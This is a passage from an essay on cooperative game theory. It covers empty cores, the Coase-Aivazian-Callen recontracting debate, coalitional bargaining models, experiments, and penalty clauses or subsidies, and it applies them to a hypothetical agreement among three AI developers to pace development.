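| All separate, all racing | −1 each | −1 each |

The pair now earns 1 even though the third developer races in response, and would earn 5 if the third kept pacing. Pacing is still efficient, because the total is 0 when all three pace and −1.5 when a pair pools its resources against a racing outsider.

An equal division gives every pair 0, which is less than the 1 it could earn alone. To keep the other two in the agreement, the third developer would be willing to give each of them 0.5 and accept −1, which is much better than −2.5. But then the third developer and either of the others would have a combined −0.5, and could earn 1 by leaving. To keep every pair from leaving, the payoffs of the three pairs must sum to at least 3. Each developer belongs to two pairs, so that sum can be at most twice the total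 of 0. The core is therefore empty, even though the outsider retaliates certainly and immediately.

A pair that leaves gains a bonus b but loses 2 because the race resumes, so it earns b − 2. If b is less than 2, a range of divisions is stable. If b is exactly 2, the only stable division gives each developer 0. If b is greater than 2, the core is empty.

The same calculation works when racing earns a developer g and reduces each rival's payoff by c, where c is between g/2 and g. In this range, a pair races, and pacing by all three is still efficient without a bonus. When everyone races, two developers together lose 4c − 2g, which is the threshold for b. With g = 3, raising c from 2 to 2.5 doubles the threshold from 2 to 4. More harmful races therefore make the agreement more stable, as long as c stays below g.

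The share of the bonus taken from the third developer does not affect the threshold, because the pair receives the whole bonus either way, but it does affect whether pacing is efficient. The best alternative to pacing is for a pair to pool its resources and race while the third developer paces. This produces a total of −2 plus the part of the bonus not taken from the third developer. If half of the bonus is taken from the third developer, pacing remains efficient until b reaches 4. For any b between 2 and 4, pacing is efficient but no division keeps it stable.

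If none of the bonus were taken from the third developer, pacing would stop being efficient at a bonus of 2, which is also where it stops being stable. If all of it were, pacing would be efficient for a bonus of any size. In this game, then, pacing can be efficient but unstable because a pair can take from the outsider.

Extending the real gain to all three developers would also solve the problem. In the example, 1.5 of the bonus is a real gain. If three pacing developers could obtain the same 1.5, for instance by sharing safety research, they could divide it equally, and each pair would receive the 1 it could earn without the third.

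### What theory proves about efficiency

*On the Core of an Economic System with Externalities* (Shapley and Shubik, 1969) describes an extreme case called the garbage game. Each person has a bag of garbage that must go in somebody's yard, and each bag lowers the yard owner's payoff by 1. With two people, each can dump a bag on the other, so each expects −1 alone, and an agreement that leaves each with one bag is stable. With three, any two can put both their bags in the third person's yard and receive only one in return. A pair can therefore secure a total of −1, while all three together always have −3. A stable division would have to give each pair at least −1, so the totals for the three pairs would have to add up to at least −3. They actually add up to −6, because each person belongs to two pairs, so no division is stable and the core is empty. The core is also empty for any larger number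 of people.

No agreement can reduce the amount of garbage, so the players lose no efficiency when a deal fails. The developers' game is less extreme. Although half of the bonus is only a transfer from the outsider to the pair, the race destroys value for all three developers.

An agreement can also fail because each party hopes to stay out while the others cooperate. *How Can Cooperative Game Theory Be Made More Relevant to Economics?* (Maskin, 2016) gives an example in which parties 1 and 2 can earn 12 together, 1 and 3 can earn 13, 2 and 3 can earn 14, and all three can earn 24. A party on its own gets 9 if the other two cooperate and nothing if they do not.

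Maskin supposes that the parties arrive one at a time, in order, and that the first to arrive tries to sign up the others. If party 2 refuses, the two of them bid for party 3. Party 1 would bid up to 4, the difference between the 13 it could earn with party 3 and the 9 it would get as an outsider. Party 2 would bid up to 5, so it wins at a price of 4 and keeps 10. Party 1 must therefore offer party 2 at least 10 at the start, and party 3 at least the 9 it could get by staying out. That would leave party 1 with only 5, so it prefers to stay out and collect 9. The other two cooperate, and the total is 23 instead of the 24 that all three could earn together.

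The equal division of 8 each is nevertheless in the gamma-core, and Chander's theory also supports it. In his theory, parties consider the final outcome of a departure. If party 1 left, parties 2 and 3 could separate, which would leave all three with nothing and a reason to return to the full agreement. Parties 2 and 3 would then end up with 16 between them instead of 14. Maskin's prediction depends on their taking the immediately available 14. Which prediction is better depends on whether they can refuse a profitable deal with each other for long enough to bring party 1 back, which would be difficult for companies losing money in the meantime.

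de Clippel and Serrano (2008), in *Bargaining, Coalitions and Externalities*, report that Maskin proved a more favourable result for cases where a merger does not benefit outsiders. With three parties, his procedure then always leads to the full agreement. The developers' game with the bonus meets this condition, so applying his procedure to it produces an agreement to pace even though the core is empty. The first developer ends with 5 and the others with −2.5 each, because each of them fears being left outside a pair. If those two could cancel their contracts, they would leave and earn 1 together. The procedure achieves efficiency by holding them to what they have signed.

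The result does not extend to four parties. In a counterexample by de Clippel and Serrano, the bargaining ends with two pairs that earn 110 in total, although the four could have earned 120 together. This happens even though the core is not empty. If the four divided the 120 as 10, 50, 50 and 10, no group would have a reason to leave.

Even with only three parties, bargaining rules can also work against the full agreement. *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities* (Montero, 2021) studies a procedure that picks each proposer at random. It proves that if everyone joins at once, the expected payoffs must be in the core of a game that gives each coalition what it would earn in equilibrium. A pair of developers can earn 1 even if the third races, so no division meets this requirement and the full agreement will not form immediately.

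Externalities can make the full agreement inefficient even when each step towards it is profitable. Suppose that three firms earn 4 each when separate, that a pair earns 9 and leaves the third with 1, and that all three together earn 11. Two firms gain by merging because 9 is more than 8, and the third then gains by joining because 11 is more than 9 + 1. But their total has fallen from 12 to 11. Hafalir (2007), in *Efficiency in coalition games with externalities*, showed that superadditivity does not rule out such cases, and found a stronger condition, similar to convexity, that guarantees both efficiency and a non-empty core. The developers' game with the bonus is not convex, because the gains shrink as the group grows. Two separate developers gain 3 by forming a pair, but adding the third gains only 1.5.

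Most of these results assume that money can move freely between the parties. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) examines agreements between parties with different goals who cannot make side payments. If each party's action contributes separately to everyone's payoff, the alpha-core is never empty. But the core can be empty if outsiders instead pursue their own interests. In the paper's example, three parties get 5, 5 and 15 when each acts alone, and an agreement could give them 6, 6 and 17. The first two prefer to cooperate only with each other, which gives them 8 each and leaves the third with 5.

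If payoffs could be transferred, the three developers could split the same total of 29 into 8, 8 and 13. The third developer would accept 13 if it realized that its alternative was 5, not 15. An agreement can therefore depend on whether the developer facing exclusion can compensate the others with something they value.

### Real harms and gains among developers

An AI developer that races could gain earlier sales, more investment and a stronger position at the frontier. Its rivals could lose customers, pay more for chips and engineers, and face pressure to shorten safety testing. Racing may also increase the chance of an accident that harms every developer, for example by leading governments to restrict the whole industry.

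Only some of these harms reduce the developers' combined payoff. When a customer moves from one developer to another, the first loses and the second gains, so competition for customers does not by itself make pacing efficient for the developers. In the example, a developer that races gains 3 and the other two lose 4 together, so at least 1 of the 4 must be a loss that no developer gains. Accident risk and wasteful duplication of spending are plausible sources of this loss.

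The bonus could come from two developers sharing computing power, research results or a model. Avoiding duplicate work would be a real gain. But they could also use their combined size to win customers, engineers and scarce chips that would otherwise go to the third developer. That part of the bonus would come at the third developer's expense, and it is what allows a pair to profit from breaking an efficient agreement.

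Some of these amounts are fairly easy to express in money. Computing power has a rental price, and companies can estimate the revenue from a group of customers, although forecasts may differ. Accident risk is much harder to price. Developers disagree about its probability, and a company can lose no more than it owns, however much an accident harms others. It may therefore underestimate the cost of racing. In the example, if two developers believe that racing costs each rival 1.75 instead of 2, they expect to lose only 1 between them when the race resumes, so a bonus of just over 1 would be enough for them to leave, even if the true threshold is 2.

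There may be no payment large enough for a developer that wants to be first because it does not trust its rivals with the technology. The game would then resemble Treutlein's example, in which the third party gains from the agreement but cannot pass those gains on to the other two.

The calculation also leaves out everyone except the three developers, including people who could suffer from an accident and customers who would benefit from faster progress and lower prices. An agreement to fix prices could have the same payoffs for the developers as an agreement to develop AI safely. Deciding whether a pacing agreement is worth having would therefore also require estimating its effects on the public.

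## What bargainers do when the core is empty

When the core is empty, no efficient deal is stable, but the parties still have to do something. Ray (2006) points out in *Binding Agreements II* that the core does not predict what they will do.

Aivazian and Callen expected the three firms to change partners endlessly. Coase thought the firms would foresee this and prefer the efficient deal. Later bargaining models predict that two of the firms will make a deal and stop there, leaving part of the possible gain uncollected.

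### Changing partners without end

Aivazian and Callen begin with an efficient deal that gives $4,750 to A, $9,750 to B and $25,500 to C. Coase retells what happens next:

- B and C have $35,250 between them but could earn $36,000 without A. They leave, and B takes $10,000 and C takes $26,000.
- A is back to the $3,000 it earns alone. A and B now have $13,000 between them but could earn $15,000, so they make a deal. Even if A keeps the whole gain, it earns only $5,000.
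- C now earns $24,000 alone. A and C have $29,000 between them but could earn $31,000, so A leaves B for C.
- B falls to $8,000, and can offer A or C a better deal than the one they have just made.

Aivazian and Callen concluded that the result would be "endless recontracting". Whichever pair has a deal, the three firms earn $39,000 in total, $1,000 less than under the efficient deal. Each change of deal has the support of two of the three firms, as when a majority of voters prefers X to Y, another prefers Y to Z and another prefers Z to X. The economist Peter Bernholz argued in 1997 that the empty core in this example is equivalent to such a cycle in social preferences.

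### Coase's argument from averages

Coase accepted that this process could go on forever and calculated the profits it would produce, assuming that the pairs always form in the same order and split each gain equally. The table gives these profits to the nearest dollar.

| Arrangement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way deal at the start | 4,750 | 9,750 | 25,500 |
| B and C make a deal | 3,000 | 10,125 | 25,875 |
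| A and C make a deal | 4,063 | 8,000 | 26,938 |
| A and B make a deal | 5,531 | 9,469 | 24,000 |
| Average over the first round | 4,198 | 9,198 | 25,604 |
| Average once the cycle settles | 4,333 | 9,333 | 25,333 |

Once the cycle settles, the firm that changes partners gets $2,667 of the new pair's $4,000 gain, its new partner gets $1,333, and the firm it leaves gets nothing. Each firm is in each position once per round, so it averages $1,333 more than it would earn alone.

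The three-way deal gives A and B $1,750 more than they would earn alone, and C $1,500 more. All three therefore do better under that deal than by recontracting. Coase was not sure whether Aivazian and Callen meant a series of short-lived contracts or only proposals. If the firms only make proposals, they continue to operate independently and earn $35,000, which makes the three-way deal look even better.

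The averages depend on the order of the deals and on how the firms split the gains, as Coase acknowledged. Suppose C takes the whole gain from each of its own deals, while A and B still split theirs equally. C then averages $26,000 and would turn down the $25,500 in the original division. A different three-way division could still satisfy everyone, because the averages under recontracting add up to only $39,000. But the firms would have to roughly agree on what those averages will be. If each expects to bargain well enough to average $2,000 more than it earns alone, they will want $41,000 in total, which is more than any three-way deal can provide.

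Bargainers also need to look far enough ahead. In Coase's table, C averages $25,604 in the first round after leaving, more than the $25,500 it gave up, so it will leave if it plans only one round ahead. In the second round its average drops to about $25,300, which puts its total profit below what it would have earned by staying.

Foresight also creates a problem for the argument. If the firms understand that the three-way deal is better than cycling, they have good reason to return to it after a pair has left. But B and C could then leave, earn an extra $375 each for a while, and come back. The prospect of endless recontracting deters them only if they expect the others not to restore the old terms. Coase mentioned that fear of lower profits might keep the firms together, but he did not insist on it and relied instead on a contract with penalties for leaving.

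Vind's criticism, written in 1983 and published in 1992, applies to both sides of the debate. Vind found a logical error in Aivazian and Callen's conclusion. He also argued that Coase's reply describes a world without equilibria, because Coase gives firms and groups of firms so many possible actions. Average profits settle down, but the agreements keep changing because at every point in the cycle two firms want a different arrangement.

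### Threats that the other side can answer

An outcome is outside the core if any party or group could profit by leaving, even if their new deal would soon collapse too. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler proposed a less demanding test in 1964, the *bargaining set*. Under this test, a threat to leave doesn't rule out an outcome if the party it is aimed at has a good enough reply.

Suppose two parties, i and j, belong to the same coalition. Party i makes an *objection* to j by naming a group that includes i but not j, in which every member would earn more than now. Party j makes a *counter-objection* by naming a group that includes j but not i. Every member of j's group must earn at least as much as now, and any member i tried to recruit must also get at least what i offered. An arrangement is in the bargaining set if every objection has a counter-objection.

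In the three-firm game, with gains in thousands of dollars, suppose A and B form a pair and gain 2 each. A could demand more by threatening to join C, keep 2.1 and give C 1.9. B can answer by offering C the same 1.9, which leaves B with 2.1, so A's threat gives it no advantage. If the split were 2.5 for A and 1.5 for B, B could offer C 2.4 and keep 1.6, and A could not match that offer and still have 2.5. A pair is therefore stable against such threats only if it divides its gain equally.

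The three-way deal also passes the test if each firm gains 1.67. A could threaten to make a deal with C that keeps 1.7 for A and gives C 2.3, but B could make C the same offer. The efficient three-way deal and the inefficient pairs are therefore all stable under the bargaining set, which gives no reason to expect one outcome over the other.

Aivazian, Callen and Irwin Lipnowski made this objection in 1987. They argued that the Coase theorem holds only if the grand coalition is stable and no smaller coalition is. But under one version of bargaining-set stability, they found that every coalition was stable except the grand coalition.

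Gangopadhyay replied in *On the coase theorem and coalitional stability* that uncertainty can bring the parties together. If each fears that the others will gang up against it, all of them have a reason to negotiate, and the grand coalition can form. The fear is reasonable in the three-firm game, since a firm outside a pair gains nothing. But it is most effective before any firms have paired up, because two firms that have already made a deal have less reason to be afraid, especially if neither can cancel it.

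### Bargaining one offer at a time

Models of step-by-step bargaining specify who can make an offer, who must accept it and what happens after a refusal. Two such models appear in *A Noncooperative Theory of Coalitional Bargaining* (Chatterjee, Dutta and colleagues, 1993) and *A Noncooperative Coalitional Bargaining Game with Random Proposers* (Okada, 1996). In both, one party proposes a group and a division of what that group can earn. The other members accept or reject in turn. If they all accept, the deal is irreversible. If one refuses, time passes and someone makes a new proposal. In Chatterjee and colleagues' model, the first party to refuse makes the next proposal, while Okada's model chooses each proposer at random.

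The main results concern *stationary* equilibria, in which a party's action depends on the current offer and on who is still bargaining, but not on how the others behaved earlier. The table shows the approximate gains, in thousands of dollars, that each rule produces when the three firms are patient, meaning that a short delay barely reduces the value of a gain to them.

| | First to refuse proposes next | Random proposer |
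|---|---|---|
| Least that a firm will accept | 2 | 1.33 |
| Proposer keeps, with one partner | 2 | 2.67 |
| Proposer keeps, with both partners | 1 | 2.33 |

Under the first rule, a firm that refuses an offer can propose an equal split to one of the others, so it will not accept less than 2. The proposer therefore keeps 1 out of 5 if it includes both other firms, but 2 out of 4 if it includes only one. Random selection gives the proposer a larger share, but a second partner still costs it 1.33 and adds only 1 to the total. Both rules therefore produce a deal between two firms, which leaves $1,000 uncollected.

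When the parties are interchangeable and patient, they all reach an agreement immediately, whoever proposes, only if the full group has the highest worth per head. The same comparison determines whether the core is empty, and here a pair is worth more per firm than the full group, 2 against 1.67. Ray shows that the connection extends to parties that are not interchangeable. If they are patient and the core is empty, no stationary equilibrium is efficient, regardless of who proposes first.

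In the random-proposer model, each firm can expect to gain 1.33 before the proposer is chosen. Adding this to what each firm earns alone gives $4,333, $9,333 and $25,333, the same averages Coase calculated. At this stage, his three-way deal would be better for all of them. But once a firm is chosen to propose, it can gain 2.67, twice the average, and has no reason to give this up. Coase's comparison is correct for firms that commit before bargaining begins, but it does not describe the choice of a firm that already has an advantage.

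A three-way division of 2.8 for the proposer, 1.4 for its partner and 0.8 for the third firm would give every firm more than the pair deal, which gives them 2.67, 1.33 and 0. Okada explains in *The Efficiency Principle in Non-Cooperative Coalitional Bargaining* why the proposer does not offer such a division. The third firm would refuse, because it can expect more in the next round, 1.33 in this game. The proposer would then lose its turn, and its own expected gain would fall to 1.33. It therefore offers the pair deal, which does not need the third firm's agreement.

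Ray traces the inefficiency to this power of refusal. A proposer considers its own share rather than the total, and it must pay every partner it adds. If only one party could ever make offers, it would choose the efficient deal because it could keep the whole gain.

### How firm is the prediction of an inefficient pair?

How often the three-way deal fails depends on how much a pair can gain. *The Stationary Equilibrium of Three-Person Cooperative Games* (Okada 2012) classifies all stationary equilibria of three-party games with random proposers. When the parties are patient and interchangeable, the three-way deal is certain if a pair can obtain at most two-thirds of the full gain, and it never forms if a pair can obtain at least three-quarters. Between these limits it forms some of the time, for example two times out of three when a pair can obtain 70%. A pair of the three firms can obtain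 80%, which is above the upper limit.

Perhaps surprisingly, patience can also make the efficient deal harder to reach. Under Okada's formula, the three firms would always reach it if a gain one round later were worth no more than 60% of the same gain today. A firm that loses so much by waiting will accept a low offer, so the proposer gives up less to include everyone. Patient firms hold out for more, so including them leaves less for the proposer.

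When the core is not empty, the bargaining rule can determine whether the parties reach the efficient deal. In Ray's example, an employer can produce 1 with either of two workers and 1.4 with both, while no group without the employer produces anything. The core includes the division that gives the employer 1 and each worker 0.2. But if the first party to refuse makes the next proposal, each worker can hold out for 0.5. Hiring both would leave the employer with 0.4, so the employer hires one and keeps 0.5. If proposers are instead chosen at random, Okada's classification implies that a patient employer will almost certainly hire both.

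The order of offers can also make a weak party delay. In another of Ray's examples, parties 2, 3 and 4 can earn 100 in any pair, while party 1 can earn only 50 with any one of them. No other group can earn anything. To make a deal immediately, party 1 would have to give its partner almost all of the 50, so it makes an offer that the others will refuse. Once two of them have formed a pair, party 1 can split the 50 with the one who remains. Ray cautions that this delay arises partly because party 1 is required to propose something.

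A more basic limitation is that the models assume stationary behavior. The parties' actions cannot depend on past conduct, so a firm cannot punish another for having excluded it. Without this assumption, almost any division, including an efficient one, can be an equilibrium among three or more patient parties. The models therefore show only that the ability to make and refuse offers is not enough to ensure cooperation when the core is empty, not that patient firms will fail to cooperate.

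### Adding the third firm later

When a pair's deal leaves $1,000 uncollected, all three firms could gain by revising it. Okada allows for this by letting the pair expand its agreement in a later round. Any new proposal must include everyone already in the agreement, and the existing terms remain in force if the proposal fails. Under these rules, n parties reach an efficient agreement in at most n − 1 rounds, even if the core is empty.

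The result can be very unequal. Suppose C makes the first proposal and chooses B. C gains 2.67 and B gains 1.33, and then they bring in A and all three divide the last 1 equally. The final profits are $27,000 for C, $9,667 for B and $3,333 for A. Okada calls C's advantage a "first-mover rent". It can lead patient parties to form a smaller group first even when the core is not empty.

This renegotiation differs from the recontracting that Aivazian and Callen described. In the final division, A and B receive a total of $13,000 but could earn $15,000 as a pair. Okada's rules hold B to its agreement with C, so A and B do not leave. The process is efficient because it allows firms to add members to a deal but not to abandon it.

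*A Theory of Negotiations and Formation of Coalitions* models negotiation among three parties whose payoffs depend on how everyone is grouped, as AI developers' payoffs do. The parties can make conditional or unconditional offers and keep negotiating as long as there are gains left to share. The model has a unique stationary equilibrium outcome. Whether real companies would reach that outcome depends on whether the first two to agree could credibly commit to each other, and whether the third would still be willing to join.

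### What people do in experiments

In *Experimental Tests of Core Theory and the Coase Theorem*, Aivazian, Callen and McCracken (2009) varied whether the core was empty and how the game initially assigned property rights. When the core was empty, participants made significantly more inefficient agreements and went through significantly more rounds of cycling, especially if property rights were ill defined.

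These findings support parts of both theories. The participants changed partners repeatedly, as Aivazian and Callen predicted in 1981, but they also made inefficient agreements, as the step-by-step models predict. Bargainers can therefore cycle through partners before settling on an inefficient deal. The role of property rights also suggests that an empty core causes more trouble in some legal settings than in others.

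Bargainers can also form a coalition by delegating power. Nash, Nagel and colleagues (2012) studied one procedure for this in *The agencies method for coalition formation in experimental games*. Participants played a three-person game for a limited number of rounds, and some were stronger because their coalitions earned more. A player could accept a transfer of power to another player instead of bargaining over every term. Repeated play may safeguard such an arrangement, since a player who feels badly treated can refuse to cooperate in a later round.

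However, formal procedures do not always work as intended. In *An experimental Nash program*, Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) compare structured with semi-structured bargaining and note that earlier experiments on coalition formation found the proposed mechanisms fragile. Even when a procedure would lead rational players to an efficient result, real people may miss the equilibrium or reject an offer that seems unfair.

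Ideas about fairness can also affect who gets left out of a coalition. *Strength Is Still a Weakness in Coalition Formation* (Wissink, van Beest and colleagues, 2021) examined this with participants in a psychology laboratory and on two online platforms. In all three settings, coalitions often excluded the player with the most resources. Strong players claimed larger shares, which made them less attractive partners. Weak players expected these claims and turned to each other from the start.

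A larger share of resources does not always mean more bargaining power. *Measured but Not Induced Perspective-taking Predicts Success in Coalition Formation* had 242 groups of three play a game in which transport companies had weights of 4, 3 and 2, and a coalition needed a total of 5. Any two companies could reach that total, so the core was empty and the company with a weight of 4 was no more necessary than the one with 2. Players who were better at seeing others' points of view tended to form coalitions more successfully, but prompting players to consider those points of view did not have the same effect.

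These games are easier to analyse than a deal among companies, partly because the players know what every pair can earn. In the transport game, they also bargained over at most a few pounds. A leading AI developer may offer partners computing power or research that no other company could supply, so its strength could make it harder to exclude.

It could also make potential partners cautious. *Too Big to Prevail* examines coalitions in which a member can demand a new split after the coalition forms. It predicts that a player can suffer from being too strong, and its experiment confirms this. A smaller developer might likewise prefer another small partner to the market leader if it expected the leader to demand better terms later. The two smaller developers could then team up even if an alliance with the leader would earn more.

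## Penalty clauses: how large they must be and who must receive them

Aivazian and Callen's firms can change partners endlessly because nothing in their contracts stops them. Coase found such contracts peculiar. An agreement to close a factory would normally run for a stated time, he wrote, and a party that broke it early would owe a penalty. He proposed that C pay A and B to close for a period of years, on these terms:

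- A factory that starts producing again pays C $10,000 per period.
- If C makes a two-party agreement with one factory, C pays the other factory $20,000 per period.

No firm would then have an incentive to break the agreement. Coase expected all three to accept the penalties, because the alternative was endless recontracting at lower profits.

He did not explain how he chose the amounts, and they are much larger than the example requires. To find the minimum, we need the *excess* of each pair, which is what the pair could earn alone minus what the agreement gives its members. The table uses the division that Coase took from Aivazian and Callen, with $4,750 for A, $9,750 for B and $25,500 for C.

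| Pair that leaves | Could earn | Gets under the agreement | Excess | Left after paying $20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | $15,000 | $14,500 | $500 | −$5,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $30,250 | $750 | $11,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $35,250 | $750 | $16,000 |

A pair loses by leaving if the penalty is larger than its excess. At this division, a penalty of $501 would keep A and B in the agreement, and $751 would keep either pair that includes C. A single firm needs no penalty, since it would earn at least $1,500 less on its own.

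If A and C make a deal without B, then B will reopen, and on a literal reading of Coase's wording it would owe C $10,000 for doing so. That payment would reduce the pair's net penalty from $20,000 to $10,000, which is still far more than its excess of $750. With smaller penalties, however, the contract would have to release an excluded factory from its promise to stay closed.

### The smallest penalty that works

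A different division changes each pair's excess but not the sum of the three excesses. As in the test for an empty core, the amounts the pairs could earn add up to $82,000, and their shares add up to twice $40,000, or $80,000. The excesses therefore always sum to $2,000, and the largest is at least a third of that.

If the firms split the gain of $5,000 equally, A gets $4,667, B gets $9,667 and C gets $25,667. Every pair then has the same excess, just under $667, and a penalty of $667 deters all of them. Any other division would need a larger penalty for at least one pair.

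Game theorists describe this calculation with the *ε-core*, which contains every division of v(N) that gives each smaller coalition S at least v(S) − ε. Here ε is the amount a coalition would lose by leaving. The *least core* is the ε-core for the smallest ε at which it is not empty. For the three firms, this ε is two-thirds of $1,000, and the least core contains only the equal split of the gain.

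*Coalitional Games for Transmitter Cooperation in MIMO Multiple Access Channels* (Yerramalli, Jain and Mitra, 2012) applies the idea to transmitters that share a wireless channel. If some of them stop cooperating, the receiver can penalize them by refusing to decode signals sent at a higher rate. Because of interference, each group's payoff depends on how the other transmitters are grouped, as in the AI developers' game. The same calculation gives the smallest sufficient penalty, given an assumption about how the outsiders will behave.

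The penalty can differ between pairs. Suppose A and B would owe C $2,000 if they left together, while the other two pairs would owe nothing. The only stable division is then $4,000 for A, $9,000 for B and $27,000 for C. C does better than under equal penalties because it can still threaten to leave with either A or B without owing a penalty. When firms negotiate over penalties, they are therefore also negotiating over how to divide the profits.

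Larger penalties make more divisions stable. With a penalty of $1,000 for every pair, A's share can be anywhere from $4,000 to $5,000, and the shares of B and C can also vary by $1,000. A penalty of $4,000 offsets everything a pair can gain by cooperating, so any division that gives each firm at least its solo profit is stable, even if one firm gets the whole gain. A penalty above $4,000, such as Coase's $20,000, only adds a margin for mistakes in estimating the profits.

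With more parties, penalties may need to apply to larger groups that leave together. In the earlier example, ten identical parties could earn 100 together and any seven could earn 77. Seven parties would receive 70 under an equal division, so they would gain 7 by leaving. To deter them, the penalty would have to make them pay the other three more than 7 in total, or slightly over 1 per leaver.

### Why the payment must go outside the pair

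Suppose the only rule in Coase's contract were that any factory leaving the agreement must pay C $10,000. If A then left to make a deal with C, A would owe the money to its new partner. The pair would still have $31,000, and C could return the $10,000 as part of their deal, so each could still end up $375 better off than before. A penalty paid within the breakaway pair only moves money between its members, so it doesn't affect whether the pair gains by leaving.

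This is why Coase's contract needs the rule that C must pay the factory it excludes. In general, a departing group S must pay more than v(S) minus the total that the agreement gives S, and the payment must go to someone outside S.

The penalty deters equally well whether it goes to the excluded firm, a charity or a public fund. Paying the excluded firm also gives it a reason to look for breaches and pursue the claim.

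It also suggests a simple rule for setting the amount: a clause that fully compensates the excluded firm will deter every pair from leaving, however the firms divide their earnings. If B and C leave, A loses $1,750, which is $1,000 more than the $750 they gain. The difference is always $1,000, because the three firms together earn $39,000 when a pair leaves and $40,000 when they all cooperate. The rule works in any three-party game in which the full agreement earns more than a pair and an outsider do separately. A judge would need to estimate the excluded firm's loss but not the pair's gain.

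A penalty much larger than the excluded party's loss can make that party want to be excluded. Under Coase's terms, an excluded A would earn $3,000 from its factory and receive another $20,000, for a total of $23,000, almost five times what the agreement gives it. To get this money, A might behave so badly that the others preferred to do without it, or falsely accuse them of making a secret deal. A penalty between $750 and $1,750 would deter B and C without giving A this incentive.

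### Paying the firms to stay

An outside party could also pay the firms to keep the agreement. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) defines the *cost of stability* as the smallest payment that would make the core non-empty. The group receives the payment only if nobody leaves.

For the three firms, the cost of stability is $1,000 per period, which raises their total from $40,000 to the $41,000 needed to keep any pair from leaving. If each firm gets a third of the subsidy on top of an equal share of the gain, each pair would lose $667 more by leaving, the same as under the minimum penalty. In any superadditive three-party game with an empty core, the cost of stability is one and a half times the minimum penalty. In a majority vote over a prize of 1, for example, the minimum penalty is one-third and the cost of stability is one-half.

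The subsidy must be paid every period, while an effective penalty costs nothing because nobody has to pay it. Bachrach and colleagues prove that in a superadditive game with n parties, the smallest subsidy that achieves stability, called the cost of stability, is at most √n − 1 times the worth of the full agreement, and that the worst cases come close to this limit. With a hundred parties, the subsidy could approach nine times the agreement's worth. If the parties are interchangeable, their proof implies that a subsidy equal to the agreement's worth is always enough.

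An outside funder would also need a reason to pay. In the smoke example, a subsidy of $1,000 raises the firms' profits by only $1,000 compared with a deal between two of them, so the funder gains nothing unless it values the clean air for its own sake. A government might have reason to subsidize AI developers, because an accident could harm people outside the industry.

The subsidy does have an advantage over a penalty before anyone has signed. It gives every pair of firms as much as they could earn elsewhere, so no pair has a reason to refuse the agreement. A penalty doesn't make the alternatives less attractive until the firms have agreed to it.

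### Penalties for three AI developers

In the three-developer example with a bonus, a pair that leaves an equal division gains 1 if the third developer responds at once by racing, and 5 if the third developer is unaware of the breach and keeps pacing for the whole period. The penalty must therefore exceed 1 + 4q, where q is the fraction of the period for which the breach stays hidden. If the third developer finds out after a quarter of the period, the penalty must exceed 2.

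The pair would have to pay this penalty to the third developer or to someone else outside the pair. Full compensation would again be enough, because the third developer loses 2.5 if it responds at once and 5.5 if it keeps pacing throughout, and both losses exceed the pair's gain.

Unlike the firms in the smoke example, a single developer may also need a deterrent. It would gain 3 by racing while the other two paced, so deterring a hidden breach by one developer requires a penalty of more than 3. These amounts cover only one period of racing. If a short burst of racing gave a developer a lasting lead, the penalty would have to exceed the value of that lead as well.

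### Getting the contract signed

A penalty clause has no effect until the parties sign it, so it cannot reduce the $36,000 that B and C can earn together by refusing to sign. Guzzini and Palestrini quote Aivazian and Callen's later point that an empty core affects the first agreement as well as any that follow. Under the division in Coase's contract, all three pairs could earn more on their own from the start than the contract would give them.

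Coase's comparison with the profits from endless recontracting gives all three firms a reason to sign, but mainly before bargaining begins. Once B and C are considering a deal that would give each a gain of $2,000, they would have to give up some of that gain to include A on equal terms.

B and C might also protect their own deal with a penalty clause. Suppose B gets $10,000 of their profit and C gets $26,000, while A earns $3,000 alone. A could offer either of them a deal in which A and that partner would together earn $2,000 more than they do now. If B and C each promise to pay the other slightly more than $2,000 for leaving with A, neither will accept A's offer. This penalty is three times the minimum for the full agreement, but still well below the amounts Coase had in mind.

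Penalty clauses can therefore protect an inefficient agreement as well as an efficient one. B and C could agree to waive their penalties and admit A, but A would get only a share of the last $1,000, as in Okada's model of expanding agreements. If two AI developers signed an exclusive partnership before safety talks began, a penalty for ending it could make a three-way agreement harder to reach, or at least much less favourable to the third developer.

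A penalty clause is a partial answer to Vind's objection that someone would have to stop pairs from doing what is best for them. The parties impose this restriction on themselves, but they must first be willing to sign the clause.

### Collecting the penalty

After a breach, the victim may accept less than the contract promises. If B and C leave, A might not want a long lawsuit. It might also want them back, because the original agreement gives A $1,750 more per period than it earns alone. B and C could offer to return if A dropped its claim. They would be less likely to get A's consent to leave in advance, since A would want at least $1,750 for it and they would gain only $750.

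A pair is deterred by the amount it expects to actually pay. With a penalty of $751, leaving would be profitable if A accepted almost any discount on its claim. With Coase's $20,000, leaving would be profitable only if A settled for less than 4% of its claim. A large penalty can also compensate for uncertain proof. If A could prove only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be twice as large to have the same effect on a pair that cares only about average profits.

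But a firm cannot pay more than it has. Under Coase's terms, A and B would together owe C $20,000 per period out of a joint profit of $15,000. Unless they had savings, they would go bankrupt before paying in full. This does not matter in the example, because collecting just over $500 is enough to deter them. But if a company has few assets and a chance at a very large market, the most a court could collect may be less than the company would gain by leaving, in which case a higher penalty in the contract would not help.

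Suppose each of the three AI developers can pay at most 2. A pair can then pay at most 4, so a penalty deters it only if its gain from leaving, 1 + 4q, is less than 4. A penalty deters a single developer only if its gain, −1 + 4q, is less than 2. In both cases the others must discover the breach before three-quarters of the period has passed. Faster discovery can therefore make up for limited assets by reducing the gain from leaving.

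Large penalties also make mistakes more expensive. If C keeps the agreement but has a 7.5% chance per period of being wrongly found to have made a secret deal, a $20,000 penalty would cost it an average of $1,500 per period. That is C's whole gain from the agreement, so it would do as well by never signing. A $1,500 penalty would deter a pair even if only slightly more than half of all breaches were detected. At the same error rate, it would cost C an average of about $113 per period.

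C might recover some of this money when other firms are wrongly found in breach, but a cautious company may still refuse the risk. The penalty should therefore be large enough to allow for missed breaches and discounted settlements, but not so large that honest parties are afraid to sign.

### Deposits paid in advance

Parties can avoid the problem of collection by handing over the money before the agreement begins. Gerber and Wichardt (2007), in *Providing Public Goods Without Strong Sanctioning Institutions*, propose a procedure for cases such as climate treaties, where no authority is powerful enough to fine those who break their promises. It has two stages:

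1. Every party decides whether to pay a deposit to a neutral institution, such as the World Bank.
2. If all have paid, each party decides whether to make its promised contribution. The institution returns the deposits of those who contribute and keeps the rest. If anyone has not paid, it returns all the deposits and the parties are free to do as they like.

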